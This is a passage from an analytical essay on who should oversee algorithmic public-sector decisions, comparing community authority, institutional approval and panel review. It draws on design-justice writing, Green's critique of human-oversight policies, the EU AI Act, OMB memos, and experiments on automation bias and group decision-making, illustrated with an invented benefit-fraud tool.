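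Airport body scanning has a human in the loop. At Detroit's airport in June 2017, an officer cleared Costanza-Chock to continue after searching them in front of a line of curious travellers. The officer's decision was correct, but the same thing will happen on the next trip because clearing a traveller doesn't change the software's two categories. Costanza-Chock writes that most trans people know how the scanners classify bodies because it affects them directly, while most other people are unaware of it.

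Costanza-Chock's book is about design justice, a movement that took shape at a 2015 Detroit workshop of thirty designers, technologists, artists and community organisers. The Design Justice Network's ten principles, released in 2018, describe everyone as an expert through lived experience and the designer as a facilitator. They also commit members to working towards outcomes that communities lead and control.

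*Design Practices*, a later chapter of the book, gives reasons to doubt two easier remedies: hiring a more diverse team and teaching the existing one to imagine other people's lives. Even diverse teams tend to picture users from the dominant social group unless someone specifies otherwise. A meta-analysis discredited "disability simulation", in which nondisabled people try getting around in a wheelchair. Participants lack the skills that wheelchair users develop, so they overestimate the loss of function, and they tend to think of solutions that imitate nondisabled ways of moving.

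The wheelchair finding is evidence against simply training caseworkers to understand what claimants go through, although a missed rent payment may be easier to imagine than life with a disability. The chapter has less direct evidence for involving claimants themselves. Costanza-Chock found no studies comparing designers' invented user profiles with including diverse users on the team.

A company can also have the relevant knowledge and change very little. After pressure from users, the dating site Tinder added more gender identities in 2016, but only as labels on profiles. The settings that determined who saw whom still offered "man" and "woman". The chapter argues that even a design team that perfectly mirrored its users would face pressure to build for the most profitable group. It therefore calls for the people most affected to lead the design process and for communities to own the process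 and its products. This goes further than the power to pause, because a community that owned the fraud tool could scrap it.

### Indigenous authority over data

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) makes the most explicit claim that communities hold this authority by right. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under "authority to control", Indigenous peoples have individual and collective rights to free, prior and informed consent in the collection and use of data about them, including data that governments gather. They also have the right to obtain the data they need to govern themselves and to develop their own rules for Indigenous data. The right to consent amounts to a veto, since an agency has no permission to train a model on a people's data if that people refuses.

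*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) presents the principles as a shift away from "regulated consultation". It bases Indigenous peoples' authority over their data on self-determination, which the United Nations affirmed in its 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. It also distinguishes Indigenous nations, which hold rights as sovereign political bodies, from other Indigenous groups and organisations, such as health-care providers, that are not sovereign. An agency seeking consent can therefore look for a nation that has its own governing body and decides its own membership.

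The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) treats the CARE principles as a minimum standard. It tells data users to put a people's own rules first wherever such rules exist, so that users remain accountable to specific rights-holders. It also notes interest in using the principles beyond Indigenous contexts, and cites work on genetic research involving Europe's Roma and on data about communities in wartime.

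The Indigenous principles fit a benefit office less well. Claimants have no government and no rules of membership, and many will stop claiming within a year. Before they could give or refuse consent as a group, someone would have to create a body to speak for them and justify its authority on grounds other than sovereignty. Styles and colleagues don't cite the Indigenous principles. Measure's "CARE Model" is a separate, twelve-step process for community projects.

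### Who wants a decision and who wants a hearing

*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of eighty participatory AI projects. The vast majority consulted communities only on narrow details. The essay also warns that builders often regain control after launch, while the system keeps changing. For example, claimants could agree on the fraud tool's target in January and find in June that the vendor had retrained the tool.

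Murphy, Taylor and Lueras (2024), in *A People's AI*, write that human-in-the-loop methods do little for grass-roots democracy. They want AI that is thoroughly grounded in the community and built through grass-roots efforts that embody "local strengths, needs, and control". Control implies making decisions, and the article's later subtitle, "Beyond Participation, Toward Genuine Democratization", also suggests this.

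The humanitarian sector's "community-in-the-loop" proposal sounds similar but is more modest. McElhinney sets it out in *Community-in-the-loop* as head of the CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in crises. She wants aid agencies to keep a human in the loop but also to involve the people affected, since that human could simply be a technical adviser at headquarters. People affected by a crisis would help design, deploy and oversee AI systems. They would know when a system influences a decision about them and have access to explanations, human review and redress. She says participation must go beyond consultation to "influence" over guardrails and red lines.

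An agency that gives refugees influence still makes the decision itself. It could do everything on McElhinney's list and then run a system that every refugee in the camp opposed. Her demand may be modest partly because of money, since she considers new AI-specific mechanisms neither realistic nor responsible while humanitarian budgets are shrinking.

| Proposal | What affected people would get | Decision or hearing |
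| --- | --- | --- |
| Styles and colleagues | A part in design, a share in defining evidence, power to pause or redirect | Decision, with details missing |
| Costanza-Chock | Leadership of the design process and ownership of the result | Decision |
| Global Indigenous Data Alliance | Consent to the use of data and their own rules for it | Decision, about data |
| Murphy and colleagues | AI with local grounding and local control | Decision, at least as an aim |
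| McElhinney | Involvement, influence, explanations and redress | Hearing |
| Ragnet | Compulsory consultation, then local committees that can modify or reject a system | Both |

Ragnet anticipates the objection that emergencies leave no time for community oversight. She answers that systems can harm the people they are meant to help if they ignore local conditions. That is a good reason to consult refugees about fingerprinting before buying scanners, but it doesn't explain how a committee with the power to reject a system would rule on one that an agency needs within two days.

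### Community authority in the benefit office

Under the essay's proposal, claimants in the invented city would join the discussion before the council adopted the tool. When asked what else could count as success, they might suggest rewriting the form that applicants keep misreading, which could prevent overpayments without delaying anyone's payments. It is unclear whether they could also refuse the tool outright, because Styles and colleagues write of shaping, pausing, redirecting and interrupting systems.

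The claimants would have less say in the design if the city bought a finished product that the vendor also sold to forty other cities. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* notes that methods for shifting decisions to the people most affected tend to produce small, custom-made systems and are hard to apply to commercial AI serving countless communities. The claimants could still bargain over the product's settings.

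Those settings include the target and the score threshold. Claimants could insist that the agency's own errors don't count as fraud. They could also oppose lowering the threshold to raise the number of flags from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, and describe how the extra waiting would affect people who live from one payment to the next. The city would present its estimate of the fraud it could catch. The essay includes both sides in this discussion but offers no method for settling it.

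Community authority would most clearly change how the tool is stopped. Suppose the city and the claimants agree to suspend a type of flag after ten similar reports of wrongly held payments in one month. The flags on shift workers would then stop at the tenth report instead of continuing past the caseworker's fortieth override.

That depends on the shift workers reporting the problem, and people who are afraid of the benefit office may keep quiet. Ten people planning fraud could also submit ten false reports, so somebody would have to check them. A second trigger based on the caseworker's override rate would pick up some of the unreported cases, which is a good reason to use statistical anomalies as well as community reports, as Teran proposes.

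Somebody would also have to decide when the pause ends. If the department head can restart the tool after two weeks, the claimants can only delay it, but if it stays off until the claimants agree, they have a veto. Styles and colleagues don't say which they want.

They also don't say who votes or by what rule. The voters could be the 1,000 flagged applicants, all 10,000 applicants, or a wider group that includes people who gave up applying. Under majority rule, a board made up mostly of claimants with steady incomes could keep a setting that harms shift workers most. If every member had a veto, one person could keep the tool switched off for everyone.

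The essay is also unclear about whether communities should decide individual cases. The principle of several humans in the loop could mean a panel reviews every flag. But the steps Teran describes all concern the system. The community teams in Measure's pilot question AI-generated material for their own projects, which is very different from ruling on a neighbour's benefit claim. The shop worker might rather show her payslips to one official with a duty of confidentiality than to a panel of people from her street. If community authority covers only decisions about the system, the caseworker keeps her job and the claimants gain power over the tool that fills her queue. If it extends to cases, the panel members will need training, access to the applicants' files and enough time to review about twenty cases a week.

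## The case for public institutions as overseers

Supporters of institutional oversight agree with advocates of community authority that a lone reviewer can't be the main safeguard, but they would have a public body, such as a city council, rule on the fraud tool. A council already has elected members and a voting rule, and courts can overturn its decisions. Before a claimants' board could rule, somebody would have to decide who sits on it and how it votes.

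In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues in detail for oversight by public institutions. He uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He distinguishes it from democratic ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces. So he criticizes relying on the people who decide individual cases, and his remedy concerns decisions about the system itself.

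### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about American risk assessments in criminal justice and the Allegheny child-welfare tool. He grouped them by their central principle.

| Approach | Policies | What it asks for | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Some human part in the decision, or protections for people when there is none | A nominal human part is enough to escape the rule |
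| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Staff who are free to depart from the output | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A reviewer who can disagree, understands the system and weighs other information | No policy defines "meaningful", and these conditions either don't help or are very hard to meet |

Twelve of the policies in the first group explicitly let people request human review of an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on people to seek review after the decision has already harmed them, when they may not know they have that right.

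The counts show which approaches exist but are a poor guide to how common each one is. Green searched for documents about two kinds of tool that were already controversial, and all ten of those documents were in the discretion group.

### The two flaws

Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly depart from risk assessments, but often by detaining people the tool recommended releasing. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also argues that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

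He bases this on "the vast majority" of the research and acknowledges the Allegheny study, in which workers overrode many wrong scores, as an exception. The later Los Angeles court trial is another partial exception, since its reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The first objection therefore now looks too strong as a general claim about what people can do. It holds up better as a warning against assuming that a reviewer will help, because the Los Angeles reviewers made the assistant's results only slightly more accurate, if at all.

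Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the scores if they may not change any sentence, and that if they do change sentences, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough for that.

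The requirement also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible, because they had put the system into use. Clyde (2021) makes a similar argument about content moderators at social networks in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. The moderators see only the posts the software sends them, and they apply the company's removal policies by ticking boxes. Clyde wants the executives who design this process to take responsibility for it.

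The second objection would apply even if reviewers were perfect. A perfect caseworker in the invented benefit office would pay every honest applicant the tool flagged, but only after a delay. She also couldn't decide that the city should rewrite its form instead of scoring people. Green adds that excellent reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose, because the agency could point to their good work.

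### Written justification, then approval

Green's remedy has two stages, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has completed both. In the first, the agency writes a report explaining why the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Some uses cannot be justified, and Green would ban police facial recognition outright. For other uses, whether an algorithm is justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair for the task, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development process.

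| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Finding two claims under the same identity number takes little discretion, so well-tested software could do most of that work. Deciding whether a wrong answer on a form was deceit or confusion takes much more, and if nobody has tested the fraud tool on that question, the caseworker should decide without seeing its score.

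If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, the report must also include evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments first with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring afterwards, such as checking overrides for racial disparities. The caseworker might keep her role, but the city would have to show that she improves the results. Defenders of the designated reviewer could accept this requirement, because it would test the good design that they say most agencies have never tried.

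In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and seeks approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green offers two models. Under the surveillance ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council discusses a department's proposal at an open meeting, then approves or rejects it. For state and federal agencies, the model is the American notice-and-comment procedure for making regulations. An agency announces a proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them, and courts often check that it did.

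The Cambridge council can refuse approval, whereas under notice-and-comment, the agency that wants the algorithm makes the final decision without needing any outside body to agree. The threat of a lawsuit gives the agency a reason to take comments seriously, but the process is still consultation, and Green says he wants approval.

### Society-in-the-loop

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) gives a different reason for taking some questions away from an individual reviewer. He argues that a human in the loop works well when everyone shares the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot and all the passengers want to land safely. When an algorithm affects large parts of society, people disagree about the goal, so they have to settle how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. For example, driverless cars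 could be made safer for their passengers in ways that put pedestrians at more risk, and being good at supervising a car doesn't help anyone decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

Rahwan sums up his proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", meaning that society-in-the-loop (SITL) combines a human controller (human-in-the-loop, or HITL) with an agreement among the people who have a stake in the system. The public and policymakers state what behaviour they expect, engineers turn this into something they can build, and somebody measures whether the system complies. He expects trouble at each step because lawyers and ethicists can't always state their expectations in a form that engineers can use, engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms that ethicists can judge, and costs that fall on third parties are hard to measure.

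One of Rahwan's own tools for the first step is an online survey about moral dilemmas for driverless cars, which had collected over 30 million decisions when he wrote. A regulator can learn from a survey what the respondents prefer, but carmakers aren't bound by the results. Rahwan says the scheme also needs government regulation and industry standards, but he doesn't specify which body should have the last word. His argument explains why the fraud threshold is a public question, since claimants and taxpayers want different things from it. Green goes further by saying who could answer it.

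### Institutionalised distrust

Neither proposal helps much if the public body is careless or has its own reasons to approve a tool. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust. Because officials may fail or abuse their power, democracies hold regular elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions.

For AI oversight, this means assuming that any overseer, from the caseworker to an outside auditor, may lack the skill for the job or have a reason to do it badly. Overseers should therefore have to justify their role, with evidence that they can perform it. They should serve for limited periods, make decisions collectively and hold limited powers. People should be able to appeal against their decisions or sue, and the public should be able to see how overseers work.

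Some of these safeguards conflict. An auditor who wants the city to renew its contract has a reason to judge the fraud tool leniently, so the city might change auditors every three years. But each change would replace an auditor that had become good at finding the tool's faults with one that needed months to learn how it works.

The distrust has to extend to the public bodies themselves. Elected governments ran both Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, but neither scheme had anyone outside the agency who had to examine the method, and could reject it, before the agency used it on claimants. An elected council could fill that role, as could a court or an independent regulator, but a council that had promised voters a crackdown on fraud might fill it badly.

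### When a majority approves

Suppose the invented city has 200,000 adult residents. The tool saves each of them a little money and delays payment to 1,000 applicants a year. The council holds an open meeting, hears from claimants and approves the tool by a large majority. The council has followed Green's procedure, and the councillors who voted for the tool could all be re-elected without any claimants' votes.

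Green's red lines offer some protection, because they rule out certain uses before any vote. But the legislatures that draw them also answer to majorities. While the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked it to draw red lines against uses such as predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned some uses, including social scoring by public authorities, but it labelled most of those on the coalition's list as high-risk rather than banning them.

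Courts can protect a minority against its own council, but only if the harm breaks a law. A claimant might win if the tool discriminated by race, but a shift worker whose irregular income keeps triggering flags might have no legal claim. A veto for claimants would protect her better, if the city could work out who speaks for them.

### When the evidence is mixed

Green argues that when evidence is weak, everyone should presume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. If the agency can't, people should go on deciding without the algorithm.

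The rule is less helpful when good evidence shows that a tool reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose the city tests its caseworkers on 1,000 old files, of which 100 are fraudulent. Without the tool, they catch 50 frauds and wrongly refuse 20 honest applicants. With it, they catch 70 frauds and wrongly refuse 45. If every mistake counts equally, the tool makes things slightly worse, with 75 errors instead of 70. If a missed fraud counts double, the weighted total falls from 120 to 105 with the tool. If a wrongful refusal counts double, it rises from 90 to 120. Green leaves the meaning of "improves" to the context, so the approving body would have to choose the weights. If the council received only an overall accuracy figure, that choice would already have been made, because such a figure counts every mistake equally.

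A default that favours the existing process is also somewhat lopsided, because nobody required that process to pass a test. The unaided caseworkers in this example miss half of the fraud. Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. The city could also collect more evidence at little risk by running the tool on new applications for a year, without showing caseworkers the scores or holding anyone's money.

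### Legal duties to consult affected people

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act come close to a duty to consult, but neither imposes one. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It doesn't have to ask for their opinion, although national labour law may require more. Informing people is the third rung of Arnstein's ladder.

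Article 27 requires deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Recital 96, in the Act's non-binding preamble, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't require them to. Deployers must notify the regulator of the results, but the regulator doesn't have to approve the assessment, so Article 27 resembles part of Green's first stage without the second. Neither provision applies before December 2027.

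For about four months, American federal agencies had a duty to consult under M-24-10, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The draft drew 208 written submissions, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), barred agencies from using AI that affected rights or safety unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. A reviewer not directly involved in developing the system had to check that judgment, though the reviewer could be another office in the same agency.

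For AI that affected people's rights, agencies also had to "consult affected communities, including underserved communities" (quoted in World Privacy Forum, 2024) and use the feedback in their decisions. *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that an agency should stop using the AI if it concluded from the feedback that the system did more harm than good. Because the agency itself drew that conclusion, the communities had a right to be heard but no veto.

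Agencies had to comply with these practices by December 1, 2024. On April 3, 2025, OMB's director replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The equivalent clause still has "consult" in its heading, but it now requires agencies to give "end users and the public" an option to submit feedback, where appropriate, and to use what they receive. It no longer mentions affected communities. An online form would probably satisfy the clause, but claimants who have never heard of the AI tool won't fill one in.

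M-25-21 closes one of the loopholes that Green found, because a system can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees its decisions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) kept that definition and required agencies to report each high-impact use individually. M-25-21 also requires a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", for people harmed by AI-enabled decisions. Before deployment, an independent reviewer inside the agency comments on the impact assessment. An official who has seen the comments then signs to accept the risk, with or without the reviewer's agreement. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can waive individual requirements for other systems, as M-24-10 also allowed.

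Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so people can't rely on it in court if an agency fails to hear them. Both memorandums bind only federal agencies. The invented city could have ignored them even if federal grants paid for its benefits, because M-24-10 only encouraged agencies to consider its practices when choosing grant criteria.

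## Does one reviewer's bias matter, and do groups do better?

Critics who say that a lone reviewer brings one person's biases to every file are claiming both that a reviewer's preferences change decisions and that adding reviewers would correct for this. Experiments in hiring and lending support the first claim fairly well. The second is true only if the added reviewers make different mistakes from the original reviewer, and five caseworkers from the same office may all make the same ones.

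### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment most relevant to the first claim. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up sets of four numbers for five minutes and play a trust game. In the game, each person received money from a lender, tripled it by investing, and chose how much to hand back. These people then served as the "applicants" for jobs and loans.

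The researchers then recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries and showed each of them twelve pairs of applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals picked one applicant from each pair. To give them a reason to choose well, the researchers paid hiring professionals more if an applicant they had picked had done more sums correctly, and bankers more if an applicant they had picked had handed back more money.

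About a third of the professionals decided without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The researchers warned the people using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice did change whom they chose, but most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it.

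| Advice | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Professionals favoured women | Professionals favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | The preference for women disappeared | The nationality bias remained |
| Generic AI | Professionals favoured men | Professionals discriminated against Italians |

A reviewer can reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias. Suppose an AI recommends the man in 80 out of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and a professional with no preference of their own follows 55% of its recommendations, regardless of gender. The professional will choose 53 men: 44 of the 80 whom the AI recommended and 9 of the 20 whom it didn't. That is much closer to an even split than the AI's own choices, but it still favors men.

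Before choosing, the professionals told the researchers which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences helped predict their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In their account, professionals overrode the fair AI to pick the kinds of applicant they liked, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences.

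However, a professional's own preferences had about the same influence with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers had worried that prejudiced people might use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this. The software's bias and the reviewer's bias seem to have added together, so they could cancel out or reinforce each other.

The experiment compares professionals who had an AI with professionals who didn't. A city that would otherwise let the software decide alone needs to know how the software's results compare with and without human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) makes that comparison for recruiting. On its gender fairness score, where higher is better, an AI's recommendations alone reached at most 0.699. When recruiters reviewed the recommendations, the score rose to 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters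 who searched by hand without any AI. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, these recruiters made an unfair tool's results fairer. The fairest results came from recruiters who searched by hand after looking through the recommendations, so seeing the AI's suggestions seems to have helped.

With a lone reviewer, the result also depends on who that reviewer is. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that prejudice explains some of the judges' departures from the algorithm's advice. It also cites a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. In the invented benefit office, a prejudiced caseworker working alone would affect all 1,000 flagged applicants. If the city divided the flags evenly among five caseworkers, she would affect only 200 applicants, but those 200 would be no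 better off. Somebody else would have to review the same files to correct her mistakes.

A second reviewer from the same company might have the same loyalties as the first. Thirteen of the professionals from the Joint Research Centre experiment volunteered for interviews and group workshops. They saw their job as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers can't represent two professions, but their answers suggest a bias that a colleague would probably share.

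*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, similarly calls for a shift from individual oversight to a system that addresses the biases of both people and software. One of its proposals is to give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, a caseworker may not realize that she refuses twice as many shift workers as her colleagues do until she sees a monthly count.

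### When people follow bad advice

Other experiments have found that people follow AI recommendations much more often. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people who got recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. If that result held in a benefit office, review by an impartial caseworker would offer little protection against a biased tool.

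Automation bias seems to depend heavily on the task and on how much the reviewer gains by checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A benefit office could create the same problem if caseworkers had to write a page of reasons to pay a flagged applicant but could refuse one with a single click.

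*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted thirteen studies by whether they had found automation bias, and nine had. The four that hadn't all tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine that had used paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that found the bias among experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence of it.

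This is encouraging for a caseworker with proper training and enough time. It also means that a professional panel may follow a machine less readily than the paid online workers in the experiments that supply most of the evidence on groups below.

### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose that five reviewers each judge a flag correctly 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the office follows the majority. The panel is right whenever at least three of them are right. The chance of this is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes:

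10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The panel is right about 84% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. One reviewer may be tired and another may misread a date, but three members rarely make such mistakes on the same file.

By the same formula, a panel does worse than a single member when its members are more often wrong than right. If five reviewers are each right 45% of the time, their majority vote is right only about 41% of the time. With eleven such reviewers, the figure falls to about 37%. This pattern is known as Condorcet's jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who worked it out.

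Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that in half of the cases the five reviewers with 70% accuracy all succeed or fail together, because the same document is missing from everyone's file or because they all attended the same misleading training. The panel is right 70% of the time in those cases and 84% of the time in the other half, where errors are independent, or about 77% overall. Shared error has removed half of the benefit of having a panel. It would also weaken the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. If each checker misses 30% of false matches, two independent checkers miss 9%, but two who share their errors in half the cases miss about 20%.

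*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured this loss in an experiment on cancer diagnosis. Participants who worked without AI were right 77.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of three participants would have been right 87.4% of the time. The actual figure was 82.1%, so pooling their judgments gave less than half of the expected improvement.

A shared AI tool can be another source of shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that when many people absorb biases from the same few AI models, they make correlated mistakes that no longer cancel out. Switching suppliers doesn't help if the new supplier's models have the same biases. In the invented city, all five members of a panel would see the same fraud score before voting.

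Prejudice can make a panel look better overall while it treats some people worse. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 flagged applicants are shift workers, and that the caseworkers all tend to mistake irregular income for dishonesty. Each caseworker is right about 40% of the shift workers and 80% of everyone else, which averages out at 70%. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of five has these results:

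| Applicants | One caseworker right | Majority of five right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 750 other applicants | 80% | 94% |
| 250 shift workers | 40% | 32% |
| All 1,000 | 70% | 79% |

The city could truthfully announce that its panel had raised accuracy by nine percentage points, even though about twenty more shift workers a year would get the wrong decision. Adding votes cancels out the caseworkers' individual quirks but strengthens the effect of a prejudice most of them share.

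Members of a real panel can also talk, and one may persuade the others. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which small groups that talked for just one minute did better together than people who judged independently. It also cites a 2019 study in which people with political biases became more accurate and less polarised when they could influence each other. But according to a 2023 study it cites on people who favour evidence for their own side, the effect depends on how strong the bias is, and small groups are more likely to reach the truth than larger ones.

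### Groups that discussed the machine's advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared individuals with small groups. They recruited 326 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and showed them profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants saw whether COMPAS, the risk tool from the *Loomis* case, predicted that a defendant would reoffend within two years, and then made their own prediction. After practice cases with feedback, 93 people each judged six defendants alone. The rest formed 92 groups of two or three and discussed each defendant in a chatroom until they agreed.

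| Result | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct about Black defendants | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Correct about white defendants | about 62% | 58.7% |

The difference in overall accuracy between groups and individuals wasn't statistically significant. Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether its prediction was right or wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. COMPAS was right about roughly 57% of the defendants in the pool. For every 100 predictions, a group would gain about seven correct answers by following more correct predictions and lose about six by following more wrong ones. If COMPAS had been right 90% of the time and groups had behaved the same way, they would have gained about ten correct answers overall,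 but if it had been right only 40% of the time, they would have lost about four. On these figures, whether a panel improves accuracy depends on how often the tool is right.

Judging from the chat logs, groups may have followed the machine because many began their discussion with its prediction and some used it to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." In such a group, the AI's prediction decides the outcome, even though the group is supposed to check it.

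Chiang and colleagues compared groups and individuals on seven measures of fairness, and groups did significantly better on one. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while for groups the gap was 1.8 points. The gap was smaller mostly because groups were more accurate about Black defendants, although they were also somewhat less accurate about white ones. The other six measures showed no significant difference, so this could be a chance result. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that groups that rely more on a biased tool always treat people less equally.

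Groups whose members thought differently relied less on COMPAS. Before the main experiment, Chiang and colleagues measured how each person's predictions changed with a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. The 13 groups whose members had opposing tendencies followed COMPAS 60% of the time, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups followed it 75% of the time. The diverse groups were no more accurate, though, and when two defendants differed only in race, they tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend, which made them less fair on that measure. Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from 13 groups. The diversity they measured was a difference of opinion about crime, which doesn't mean that anyone in the group knew more about the defendants' lives.

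*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, reports a better result from a much smaller experiment. The researchers gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 students, some working alone and others in six groups of four. Everyone received answers that appeared to come from an AI chatbot, but the researchers had written them and made six wrong. Students who worked alone with the chatbot solved 69% of the puzzles, about as many as the chatbot. Groups that saw its answer before their discussion solved 79%, and groups that talked first solved 75%. Students in groups were also less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one from the chatbot.

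Natali and colleagues call discussion with peers the most powerful boost to performance, but their error counts don't clearly support this. The groups that talked first began with 38 errors. They had 32 after discussion and 19 after seeing the chatbot's answer and talking for another minute. With so few groups, any of these differences could easily change in a larger study.

The type of task probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. A student who works out why a number doesn't belong in a sequence can show the others that she is right, but nobody in a chatroom can prove that a stranger in Florida will commit another crime. A benefit office faces both kinds of question. A caseworker who notices that the payslips add up can show her colleagues the sum, so a panel should handle that well. It is much harder to show whether an applicant meant to deceive the office,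 and a panel that can't settle this may turn to the fraud score.

### Second opinions and devil's advocates

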